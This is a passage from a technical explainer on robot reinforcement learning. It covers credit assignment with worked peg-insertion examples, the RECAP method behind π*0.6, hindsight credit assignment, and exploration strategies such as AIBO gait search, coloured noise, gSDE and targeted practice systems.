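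In the failed trial, the grasp gets $0.275-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.8$, that is −0.525, so one unlucky push still makes a good grasp look bad. With a correct value function, $\lambda=0$ is better here because a straight grasp gets +0.275 every time, whereas at $\lambda=1$ it can get anything from −0.725 to +0.575. But with the value function that predicts 0 everywhere, $\lambda=0.8$ gives the straight grasp 0.46 on average and the tilted grasp 0.04, which at least ranks them correctly.

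Real robots take many more than two steps, which changes which values of $\lambda$ are sensible. At 50 commands a second and without discounting, $\lambda=0.8$ multiplies a TD error one second later by about 0.00001, while $\lambda=0.99$ multiplies it by about 0.6. Credit for an action's much later effects has to come through the value function.

### Changing the policy

The learner now has a credit for each action and has to change the policy accordingly. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change them to raise the expected return:

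$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change that makes the action more likely. Multiplying it by the estimated advantage makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, in proportion to how good or bad they were. The update is then

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J$$

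Suppose one number $\theta$ sets the probability of a straight grasp to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ the probability is a half, and the gradient of the log-probability of a straight grasp is 0.5. With a step size of 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the effect visible, the failed trial has these results:

- Crude credit of −0.725 lowers the probability of the straight grasp from 50% to 41%.
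- TD credit of +0.275 raises it to 53%.
- Credit of −1.0 lowers the probability of a hard push after a straight grasp from 50% to 38%. The true advantage of −0.1 would have lowered it only to 49%.

Practical algorithms therefore average over a batch of trials and take smaller steps. PPO also restricts how far a batch can move the policy.

The formula also explains why subtracting a baseline is safe. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the baseline contributes

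$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So a bad baseline makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change its average, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. The TD error has no such protection, because it also uses the value function for the next situation, which does depend on the action.

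Credit estimates also go out of date when the robot's behavior changes. If the arm stops pushing hard, the value of a straight grip rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the robot has to update its value function. If the arm never pushes hard, its trials can't show what a hard push would have done, which is one reason policies vary their actions.

### Choices made at the same moment

These methods divide credit over time, but not among choices the robot makes at the same moment. The robots that Amin and colleagues used have two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, so one command sets fourteen positions, and the advantage is a single number for all fourteen.

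If the peg arm had to choose its grasp and its push in a single decision, there would be no situation in between for a value function to evaluate, and both choices would get −0.725 after the failed trial. Averaging over many trials would still separate their credit, giving the straight grasp an advantage of +0.275 and the hard push −0.075. Most algorithms rely on this averaging, which takes longer when more choices vary at once because each choice adds noise to the credit of all the others.

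A more precise method compares the push with the alternatives while holding the grasp fixed. The expected return with a straight grasp is 0.6, so the hard push in the failed trial gets −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0, as it did when the decisions came one after the other. But this requires the learner to predict returns for combinations it may rarely have tried. The push also has no fixed share of the return, because its effect depends on the grasp. Replacing a gentle push with a hard one lowers the expected return by 0.2 with a straight grasp and by 0.1 with a tilted one.

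Reward terms are easier to separate, since the composite reward is a sum. Each term has its own return and its own value function, and the advantages add up:

| Action | Success | Time | Force | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight grasp | +0.325 | −0.05 | 0 | **+0.275** |
| Hard push after a straight grasp | +0.05 | 0 | −0.15 | **−0.1** |

The second row shows that the arm avoids the hard push only because of the force penalty. An engineer who disagreed with the result would know to look at the weight on that penalty. *SSR* uses separate value functions in this way.

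### Learning action values directly

A robot can also learn without a policy gradient. In Q-learning, it estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it applies

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The bracket is again a TD error, but it contains the best next action instead of the policy's average. For the coin-tossing arm, a straight grasp is worth 0.6, because half of the pushes that follow are hard. Q-learning gives it 0.7, because the best next push is always the gentle one. The grasp gets no blame for bad pushes that the arm could have avoided.

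This also makes old data more useful. The update needs only the action, the reward and the next situation, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the action. A basic policy gradient needs trials from the current policy, so the robot has to collect new ones after every few changes.

One drawback is having to find the action with the highest value. This is trivial with two pushes to choose from but hard with fourteen continuous joint positions, so many robot algorithms use the learned action values to train a policy that picks good actions.

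Taking the maximum also favours estimates that are too high by luck. If the arm has tried a gentle push only once after a tilted grasp, and the peg happened to slip in, its estimate for that push may be 1.0 when the true value is 0.1. The update then uses this 1.0 to raise the estimate for the tilted grasp, which looks better than the straight one until more trials correct the error.

### RECAP: credit for a robot that makes coffee

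Credit assignment is hard in practice because trials are long, whereas the peg trial had only two decisions. Amin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that picks up a portafilter, the metal basket with a handle that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot struggles only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter into the espresso machine, and the insertion fails because of the earlier grasp. They did not measure this case, but it is the same problem as the peg trial, with thousands of commands instead of two decisions.

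Their method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They published it in November 2025 with the π∗0.6 model and presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026.

RECAP's reward penalises every step and, much more heavily, failure, so its value function predicts minus the number of steps left when a trial is going well and a large negative number when it is going to fail. Because tasks differ so much in length, training rescales the predictions to between −1 and 0, according to the longest trial allowed for each task.

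The value function is a neural network built around a vision-language model with 670 million parameters. It takes the robot's observation and instruction and assigns a probability to each of 201 ranges of returns. It learns from observed returns, so it is a Monte Carlo estimate. Amin and colleagues concede that action values learned from TD errors could be better in principle, but they found their version simple and highly reliable.

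To judge an action during the training on a particular task, the system looks 50 steps ahead:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49}r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 steps to go. If it predicts 2,900 after the next 50 steps, the robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, and the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50. If it predicts 3,100 because the robot has just crumpled the shirt, the advantage is −150. Progress at the expected pace gives an advantage of zero. RECAP can therefore favour faster actions even among those from successful trials.

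At 50 commands a second, 50 steps last one second. A bad grasp of the portafilter therefore gets negative credit only if the value function lowers its prediction within about a second of the grasp, long before the insertion fails. This requires the network to have learned from earlier trials that a grip at that angle leads to failure.

#### How the advantage enters the policy

An ordinary policy gradient needs the probability of each action the robot took. π∗0.6 produces its movements by flow matching, which refines random numbers into a short sequence of commands. The probability of those commands is impractical to calculate, so RECAP doesn't use a policy gradient.

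Instead, the system turns each advantage into a label. It adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the policy's instruction if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy is then trained to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with its label. When the robot works, it always gets the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that came with that label in training. It doesn't need the value function while working, so the method adds no delay.

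Bayes' rule shows why imitation with labels can improve a policy. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, then

$$\pi(a\mid o,\text{positive})\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o)\;P(\text{positive}\mid o,a)$$

An action that often earns the positive label becomes more likely than it was in the data, and one that rarely earns it becomes less likely.

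The peg example shows that the threshold matters a lot. After a straight grasp, a gentle push scores +0.3 if it succeeds and −0.7 if it fails, while a hard push scores 0 or −1.0. With a threshold of 0, only successful gentle pushes get the positive label, so the trained arm always pushes gently, which is the right choice. With a threshold of −0.1, every successful push gets the positive label. Gentle pushes succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 90%, so the trained arm pushes hard 53% of the time, slightly more often than before training. Training makes the arm slightly worse because the label records only whether an advantage exceeded the threshold, not by how much.

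Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own trials counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded but was slow, they raised it so that only about 10% did. They write that these settings worked well but may not be optimal, and that more systematic studies would be valuable.

When a human operator takes over to correct the robot, all of the operator's actions get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. This is sensible if operators are skilled, though Amin and colleagues note that no operator can guarantee the best possible action.

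#### Tasks and results

The tests covered five tasks. A trial counted as a success only if human raters judged that it met the task's quality criteria within a time limit.

| Task | Time limit |
|---|---:|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts and stack them | 200 s |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 s |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 s |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s |
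| Assemble, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s |

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with four others: its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6, π∗0.6 before any training on the task, and π∗0.6 after further training on demonstrations alone. The version trained on demonstrations is the toughest comparison because the robots began their own practice with it, and the gains in throughput and reliability on espresso and varied laundry are measured against it. The final model succeeded in more than 90% of trials on all the main tasks except varied laundry.

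The T-shirt-and-shorts task gives the clearest evidence for learning from reward because the team used no human corrections in it. After two rounds of 300 trials each, the robots folded 50% more items per hour. In box assembly, each round added 600 autonomous trials and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

Two other methods, advantage-weighted regression and a version of PPO, learned from the same robot data on the T-shirt-and-shorts task. Advantage-weighted regression imitates actions more strongly when their advantage is higher and largely ignores the bad ones. It reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were slow. The PPO version stayed stable only with a very tight limit on how much the policy could change. Both methods fell far short of RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting policy.

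This comparison is between ways of using credit that the learner already has, and advantage-weighted regression even used RECAP's own value function. None of the reported comparisons tests the value function against something cruder, such as giving every action in a successful trial a positive label, so we can't tell from these results how much the step-by-step credit contributed. Amin and colleagues do show a handful of trials, selected by the company, in which the predicted value falls just when a robot makes a mistake, such as tipping over a water filter while taking it out of a fridge.

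In the collar task, the starting policy often folded the shirt with the collar the wrong way. After two rounds of RECAP, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper presents this as learning from reward alone, but the appendix to its 2025 version also lists 658 trials with human corrections for this task, so some of the improvement may have come from those corrections.

### When the value function is wrong

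More data improves an undertrained value function, but it may not help one whose inputs lack relevant information. Suppose the camera doesn't show whether the grip on the peg is straight or tilted. The value function must then predict the same value for both grips, and the most accurate prediction is the average of 0.7 and 0.05, which is 0.375. The TD error becomes −0.1 + 0.375 − 0.325 = −0.05 for a straight grasp and +0.05 for a tilted one. The arm learns to tilt because the TD error reflects the time a tilted grasp saves but not the harm it does.

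More trials won't correct this, because 0.375 is the right average. The remedy is to give the value function more information, such as force-sensor readings or a history of recent observations, or to raise $\lambda$ so that the actual outcome counts for more. Amin and colleagues assume that the current observation fully describes the situation, and they acknowledge that this isn't generally true. With a one-second lookahead, RECAP would be vulnerable to this problem whenever a mistake stays invisible for more than a second.

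### Actions that merely accompany success

Suppose the peg arm also turns its wrist left or right at random before each grasp, and the turn has no effect. Every left turn in a successful trial still gets credit for the success. The true advantage of turning left is zero, and the credit would average out to that over thousands of trials, but probably not over 20. The coin-tossing arm's return has a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the average returns for ten left turns and ten right turns could easily differ by 0.2. The real difference between gentle and hard pushes, averaged over both grasps, is 0.15, so after 20 trials the wrist turn can look more important than the push.

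If the learner acts on this, it will turn left more often and collect less evidence about turning right. The habit is harmless here, but on a real machine it may waste time or cause harm when the setting changes.

More data doesn't always correct misplaced credit. Suppose the records come from several human operators, and the most skilled one happens to pause before each insertion. Pauses then come before success in every batch, however large, and a learner that can't tell the operators apart will credit the pause. The only reliable way to find out whether pausing helps is to have the same policy sometimes pause and sometimes not. RECAP's rule for corrections carries a similar risk, since it also gives the positive label to any pointless movement an operator makes while taking over.

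### Totals that are not sums

Most of these methods assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, but some scores are not. For example, if the peg arm can push twice and the force penalty depends only on its hardest push, the penalty is 0.3 whether it pushes hard once or twice. A hard second push adds nothing to the penalty if the first was hard and adds 0.3 if the first was gentle, so there is no fixed reward for pushing hard that the learner could add up.

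*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological research showing that people give disproportionate weight to remarkable moments when they judge an experience. The paper calls a score that weights moments unequally in this way a composite delayed reward. "Composite" here refers to how the moments combine into a total, not to a weighted sum of aims such as speed and force.

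The experiments took simulated control tasks that normally give a reward at each step, hid those rewards and gave the learner only a total every 5 to 500 steps. Suppose two steps earned hidden rewards of 1 and 3. The four ways of forming the total would give:

| Rule for the total | Result for 1 and 3 |
|---|---:|
| Plain sum | 4 |
| Sum of the squares | 10 |
| Square of the sum | 16 |
| Average weighted heavily towards the highest reward, times the number of steps | about 6 |

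A learner that receives a reward of 16 and assumes it is a plain sum will look for rewards for the two steps that add up to 16. Earlier methods did this, often giving each step an equal share.

Tang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict two numbers for each step, a reward $\hat r_t$ and a weight $w_t$, so that the weighted sum matches the total:

$$\hat R=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

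The predicted reward for a step may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the weight may depend on the whole sequence, including later steps. The learner then trains its policy on the predicted step rewards.

On five tasks, including three walking and running ones, the new method did better than most of the six methods it was compared with when the total wasn't a plain sum, and about as well as the best of them when it was. As expected, the weights stayed close to 1 for plain sums and peaked at the best moments when those dominated the total. However, the evidence is limited. The new kinds of total were tested with only three runs per setting, all the tests were in simulation, and the totals came from formulas the researchers chose rather than from people's judgments.

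A learner can avoid the problem by crediting every action with the trial's total score. The policy gradient remains correct even if that score isn't a sum of rewards from individual steps, but all the noise returns. A value function can still reduce some of the noise if its input includes enough information about what has already happened. In the espresso task, dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee makes the trial a failure even if the robot then serves the cup. If the spill is out of view, a prediction based on the current image may not account for that failure.

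### Assigning credit in hindsight

A different approach starts from the outcome and reasons backwards. It asks how much more likely the action is, now that the outcome is known. Ramesh and colleagues build on this idea, which dates from 2019. A hindsight model learns the probability $h_k(a\mid s,r)$ that the robot took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that it received reward $r$ some $k$ steps later. Dividing by the policy's ordinary probability of the action gives a factor that says how strongly the reward is connected to it:

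$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,r_{t+k})}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_{t+k}\right]$$

For the peg arm, we treat success as the only outcome of interest. The coin-tossing arm succeeds in 52.5% of trials, and 81% of those successes follow a straight grasp. The factor is 0.81/0.5 = 1.62 for the straight grasp and 0.38 for the tilted one. Each success therefore counts mostly in favour of the straight grasp, even when the arm tilted the peg and got lucky. For the meaningless wrist turn, the factor is 1 in both directions, so neither direction gets more credit than the other. The method therefore avoids favouring actions that merely accompany success, as long as the hindsight model is accurate.

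An earlier version of the method, COCOA from 2023, used these factors for later rewards but credited each immediate reward in full to the action just taken. Ramesh and colleagues show that this can be very noisy and apply the factor to immediate rewards too. In a test with two actions, very noisy rewards and a perfect hindsight model, the variance of the estimated gradient fell from 5.99 to 0.11. They prove that the new version is never noisier than COCOA when a trial is a single decision or all the reward comes at the end, but it can be noisier in other tasks.

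They then tested it with a hindsight model learned along with the policy. In one simulated task, only the first of 50 actions matters. That action adds or subtracts 0.02 at the end, while random rewards along the way shift the return by about 0.7 in either direction. The new method learned faster than COCOA and than standard methods with a value function and $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.8 or 1.

Another task was a catching game in which the paddle stops responding after a set number of steps, so the learner must act early and wait for the result. When the paddle froze after 4 of about 40 steps and the random rewards were large, a standard method with $\lambda=0.8$ failed almost completely, but the hindsight method did well. With smaller random rewards, the standard method was best at nearly every delay.

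The hindsight method did worst on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and leg contact. The standard method learned faster and performed far better by the end. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that combining several factors in one reward makes it hard to identify the responsible action with the hindsight model. If so, that is a serious obstacle to using the method on robots, whose rewards usually combine many terms. Separate hindsight models for each term might help, but the researchers didn't try this, and none of their tests used a robot. Unlike RECAP, which can keep training on everything its robots have ever recorded, the hindsight model also needs recent trials, because the connection between actions and outcomes changes whenever the policy does.

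## Exploration: why the learner runs many small experiments

Credit assignment works only on actions that the robot has taken, so it depends on exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Robots need a great deal of exploration, and the argument for this is short:

1. The learner has no formula for how its actions change the return.
2. It can therefore only compare the outcomes of actions it has tried.
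3. Each outcome depends partly on chance.
4. So it has to vary its actions and average the results of many trials.

Engineers can save trials by weakening each of the premises. One premise is that the learner has no formula for how an action affects the peg, because that depends on friction, the shape of the rim and the exact grip. It only has a formula for how its adjustable numbers affect the probability of each action, which the policy gradient uses. An accurate simulator with differentiable equations would let a computer calculate which change to the push raises the return, without trial and error. In practice, simulators mostly make the experiments faster. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes training that processed about a quarter of a billion simulated steps in roughly four hours. A real robot taking 50 steps a second would need 58 days without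 a break to take that many.

The learner can also build a model from its own trials. Lizotte, Wang and colleagues object in *Automatic Gait Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression* that most methods for tuning a robot's walk discard the results of expensive trials after each small improvement and don't model the noise in those results. Their method still requires trials, but it uses Gaussian process regression to fit a statistical model to all the trials so far. The model predicts the results of settings the robot hasn't tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

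Demonstrations reduce how much the robot has to try. An arm that starts from recordings of competent peg insertions doesn't need to try driving the peg into the table. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) describes a system called RL-100 that begins with human demonstrations and then improves on a growing collection of recorded trials. It saves live exploration for the end, to raise success from about 95% to over 99%. Lei reports 900 successes in 900 trials across seven tasks on real robots, though these are the developer's own figures.

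A robot that starts with a poor policy may find nothing to learn from when it explores. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) tests a method that trains a policy further on its own successful trials. The researchers couldn't apply the method to three tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark because the starting policy never succeeded. Even a policy that succeeds once in a hundred trials has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

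Chance also affects the reward in each trial, and its effect is hard to remove on a real robot. A simulator can replay a trial from exactly the same starting position and change only the robot's action. A real robot can't repeat its starting position exactly, so the learner has to average the results of many trials.

### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose the arm tries each of two options $n$ times and compares the average returns. The standard error of the difference, its typical error due to chance, is

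$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two options' returns. A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of two standard errors. If the true difference is $d$, this requires

$$n=\frac{4\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{d^2}$$

After a straight grasp, success adds 1 to the return and the choice of push fixes the rest, so the variance for each push is the chance of success times the chance of failure. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the gentle push and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the hard one, which sum to 0.25. The expected returns differ by 0.2, so the arm needs 4 × 0.25 / 0.2² = 25 trials of each push.

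| Comparison | True difference | Sum of variances | Trials per option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight or tilted grasp, with the push chosen by coin toss | 0.55 | 0.2875 | 4 |
| Gentle or hard push after a straight grasp | 0.2 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Gentle or hard push after a tilted grasp | 0.1 | 0.30 | 120 |
| Success rate of 98% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.0295 | 1,180 |

Halving the difference between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart, so a robot can find large improvements quickly but take a very long time to find the last few percent. The difference in the last row matters in a factory, because an arm with a 98% success rate fails twice as often as one with 99%. Telling those two apart takes 2,360 trials in all, or about 39 hours at one trial a minute.

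Even with 25 trials of each push, the hard push wrongly looks better about one time in forty, and the measured difference is less than two standard errors about half the time. With a single trial of each, the hard push looks better 18% of the time.

Exploration also lowers return. Each hard push after a straight grasp reduces the expected return by 0.2, so 25 of them reduce it by 5. If the arm then performs a thousand insertions, pushing gently instead of hard gains 200. Exploring is worth it here, but it wouldn't be if the arm had only ten more pegs to insert. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

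### Why the variation is random

Random variation gives a robot the same advantage that randomly assigning patients to treatments gives medical researchers. Records alone can mislead, as in the example of the operator who pauses before each insertion. Suppose an operator tends to push hard when the grasp looks bad, and does so after 90% of tilted grasps but only 10% of straight ones. If half the grasps are tilted, hard pushes in the records will have succeeded 36% of the time and gentle ones 73%. Hard pushing actually raises the chance of success after either kind of grasp, but it seems to halve the success rate because most hard pushes follow tilted grasps and most gentle ones follow straight grasps.

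If the arm instead tosses a coin to choose each push, hard and gentle pushes follow the same mix of grasps. Hard pushes then succeed 60% of the time and gentle ones 45%. An analyst could also correct the operator's records by comparing pushes within each type of grasp, but only if the records show the grasp. A coin toss balances even factors that nobody recorded, such as a worn gripper or a slightly bent peg. Some imbalance remains by chance, but it shrinks as trials accumulate.

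Random variation also lets each trial test several things at once. If the arm chooses at random between two grasps and, separately, between two pushes, then over 100 trials it will use each grasp and each push about 50 times. The same trials can therefore be used to compare both the grasps and the pushes, though with more noise.

### Why the variations are small

The peg arm chooses between two pushes, but a real arm chooses a force, an angle and a speed, each from a continuous range. The learner usually makes small random changes to its current behaviour, partly because most large random changes to a working movement ruin it, and some break the robot.

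The other reason is mathematical. Over a short range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return at a setting $\theta$, then

$$J(\theta+\varepsilon)-J(\theta-\varepsilon)\approx 2\varepsilon\,J'(\theta)$$

By trying values slightly above and slightly below $\theta$, the learner can find the slope $J'(\theta)$, which shows which way to move. A single large change shows how good one distant setting is, but little about the settings in between.

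Variations can also be too small. If returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from trial to trial, the difference between the two settings equals two standard errors when

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2 J'(\theta)^2}$$

Halving the size of the change requires four times as many trials, so the best size is roughly the largest at which the robot still works and the slope stays about the same.

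A learner that tries only small variations can get stuck. For example, a robot might walk fast with short steps, faster with long steps, and slowly with anything in between. If it starts with short steps, every small variation slows it down, so it keeps taking short steps. More trials won't help, because short steps are better than slightly longer ones. This is a local optimum, like the peg arm that learns to do nothing.

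### How robot dogs learned to trot faster

Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, ran this kind of search entirely on real robots. They used the Sony AIBO, a small commercial robot dog that universities entered in robot soccer tournaments, where speed often decided the game. They had no accurate simulator of the AIBO.

Twelve numbers defined the AIBO's walk, including the height and length of the path that each foot followed, the height of the body and the time per step. The score was forward speed alone. Three AIBOs walked back and forth between landmarks, timed themselves and sent the results to a computer. Each round of learning had four steps:

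1. The computer generated 15 variants of the current walk. In each variant, it randomly raised each of the twelve numbers by a small fixed amount, lowered it by the same amount or left it alone.
2. The robots walked each variant three times, because single timings were noisy. The 45 crossings took about seven and a half minutes.
3. For each number, the computer worked out the average speed of the variants that had raised it, lowered it and left it alone.
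4. If leaving the number alone gave the best average, the computer didn't change it. Otherwise, it moved the number in proportion to the difference between the "raised" and "lowered" averages, and scaled the twelve changes so that every round took a step of the same overall size.

In Kohl and Stone's illustration, the average speed is 210 millimetres per second with one of the numbers lowered, 220 with it unchanged and 240 with it raised. The adjustment before scaling is therefore 240 − 210 = +30.

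Because all twelve numbers varied at once, each setting of each number appeared in about five of the 15 variants. Changing one number at a time would have taken 125 variants to test each setting five times. Varying them together made each setting's average noisier, because the other eleven numbers were changing too.

After 23 rounds, the AIBOs walked at 291 millimetres per second, give or take 3. The training took just over 1,000 crossings and about three hours, and people only had to change the batteries. The team's best hand-tuned walk had reached 245, and the best from any team 254. A team from the University of Newcastle had meanwhile produced a slightly faster learned walk, at 296.

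The result surprised its designers, who had assumed that the ideal trot would always keep two feet on the ground. The learned settings had each foot on the ground only 43% of the time.

Kohl and Stone also tried several starting points:

| Starting walk | Result |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Violent movements and frequent mechanical failures |
| Slightly tuned by hand | 186 mm/s, with learning too slow to be useful |
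| Roughly tuned by hand | 291 mm/s |
| Finely tuned by hand | 260 mm/s, after escaping a local optimum |

The finely tuned walk was a worse starting point than the roughly tuned one because small changes to it made the robot slower. There were few runs, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Kohl and Stone's companion paper, *Machine Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004), compares the method with three others, using two runs of each. One of these, which simply adopts the fastest variant in every round, also beat the hand-tuned walks. The other two, which were more sophisticated, did worse and searched a much smaller range of walks. One of them, the amoeba algorithm, improved to about the level of the two simpler methods once Kohl and Stone made it search more widely. In a separate simulated test, it did well with little noise but much worse as the noise increased.

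### Ways to vary a robot's behaviour

The AIBOs explored by changing the numbers behind a whole walk. Learning algorithms for robots more commonly add noise to each action:

$$a_t=\mu_\theta(o_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\mu_\theta(o_t)$ is the action that the policy would choose without noise, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random number at every step. Adding this noise is easy and often works very well in simulation, but on a real machine it makes the motors jerk back and forth many times a second. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried it on a robot neck that moves by pulling on tendons, and had to stop early because the noise was damaging the tendons.

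Independent noise also explores poorly, because successive movements mostly cancel out. After fifty steps of equal size, each randomly forwards or backwards, a gripper is typically only about seven step lengths from where it began ($\sqrt{50}\approx 7$), compared with fifty if every step had gone in the same direction.

Time-correlated noise drifts instead of jumping, so the robot keeps moving the same way for a while. Researchers name its varieties after colours, according to how the strength $S$ of the noise depends on the frequency $f$:

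$$S(f)\propto f^{-\beta}$$

White noise has $\beta=0$, so every step is independent. Red noise has $\beta=2$ and consists mostly of slow drifts. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) describes pink noise, with $\beta=1$, as a kind of middle ground.

In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) moved a simulated arm with noise alone for 50 steps at a time. The gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres with white noise, 47.0 with pink and 61.4 with red. Red noise was also 19 times less jerky than white.

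Correlated noise doesn't always make the robot learn faster, so the best argument for it is that it protects the robot. López and Cruz trained policies 6,000 times on four simulated tasks, with different colours of noise and with schedules that changed the colour during training. On a simple reaching task, pink and red noise raised the success rate, averaged over training, from 55% to about 67%. On a task of picking up and placing a block, the robot learned significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 alternatives to white noise. No alternative gave a significantly better final policy. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) similarly concludes that the best colour depends on how much exploration a task requires. López and Cruz recommend red noise mainly because the robot learned about as efficiently with it as with pink noise and moved with much less jerk.

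Another option is to disturb the policy's parameters:

$$a_t=\mu_{\theta+\varepsilon}(o_t)$$

The learner draws $\varepsilon$ once and keeps it for a whole trial, so the robot behaves consistently, as if it had a slightly different policy. This works well for the AIBO's twelve parameters, but it is harder to tune for a neural network with many more.

Raffin and colleagues proposed a compromise called generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE). The noise depends on what the robot senses, so the same situation produces the same noise until the learner draws new noise after a set number of steps. They compared the methods on four simulated walking tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. Here are the results for two of the tasks. Jerkiness runs from 0 for constant actions to 100 for actions that jump between the extremes at every step.

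| Exploration | Ant: return | Ant: jerkiness | Hopper: return | Hopper: jerkiness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No added noise | 2,600 | 2.0 | 1,661 | 1.8 |
| Independent action noise | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| Time-correlated noise | 2,849 | 2.3 | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| Parameter noise | 3,294 | 2.1 | 1,685 | 2.2 |
| gSDE, new draw every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |

On the real robot neck, two hours of training with gSDE produced a controller with average errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees, about as precise as one engineers had built from a physical model. However, López and Cruz found that gSDE learned less efficiently than white noise on their tasks. They drew new noise only once per trial, and Raffin and colleagues had already warned that infrequent draws can limit exploration in long trials. The tasks also differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

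### Choosing what to practise

None of these kinds of noise directs the robot towards the things it does badly. An arm that grasps well but often fails at pushing will spend much of its time repeating successful grasps. A system can instead choose which task, or which part of a task, to practise.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, describe FIND, a system that does this with a real robot arm. The arm has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out again. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies from a camera image which tasks are now possible, so people rarely have to put the objects back. Each possible task gets a weight of

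$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\;1-\hat p_i)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. FIND then picks a task at random in proportion to the weights. If three tasks are possible and the arm has recently succeeded at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. FIND picks the weakest task 57% of the time.

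Over five runs, the average success rate across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to human judges. One run made 456 attempts in six hours, and people had to rearrange the objects 30 times, mostly because the arm had dropped something in an awkward position. Without the weighting, the policy improved noticeably more slowly. A success rate estimated from 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points for a task the arm completes half the time. An error in this estimate does little harm, because the arm just practises a somewhat less useful task.

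A bigger weakness is that the rule gives the most weight to tasks the robot always fails, even though those attempts contain no success to learn from. Fang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the starting VLA already has some competence at every task.

*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single long task. The whole task succeeds only if every part does, so its success rate is roughly the product of the parts' rates. If four parts work 95% of the time and a fifth works 30% of the time, the whole task works 24% of the time. Raising the fifth part's rate to 60% would double the whole task's rate, while making the other four perfect would raise it only to 30%.

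PARTS keeps the existing policy for the parts of a task that work and trains a small correction for each part that often fails. The robot gets a reward at the end of the part, usually after 3 to 15 seconds, instead of at the end of a task that can last two minutes, which also makes credit assignment easier. PARTS still explores by adding random noise, but only to the corrections and within tight limits. When the robot sorts LEGO bricks, for example, the correction can change only how far the gripper opens.

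With 17 minutes of practice, PARTS raised the share of bricks sorted from 54% to 82%. When the task was to unplug a cable and plug it in elsewhere, 29 minutes of practice raised successes from 10 to 19 in 20 trials. The best competing method succeeded in 14 of 20 after the same amount of practice. These times exclude resets and pauses for training. PARTS beat the starting policy by 3.7 standard errors but the competitor by only 2.2, so its advantage over other methods is much less certain than its improvement over the starting policy.

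Targeted practice can produce its own local optima. When learning to insert earbuds into their case, the robot practised repeatedly with the case in nearly the same position and could learn corrections that failed when the full task left the case at a different angle. Su and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, then put them back on the robot to collect more data. The success rate was lower without this step.

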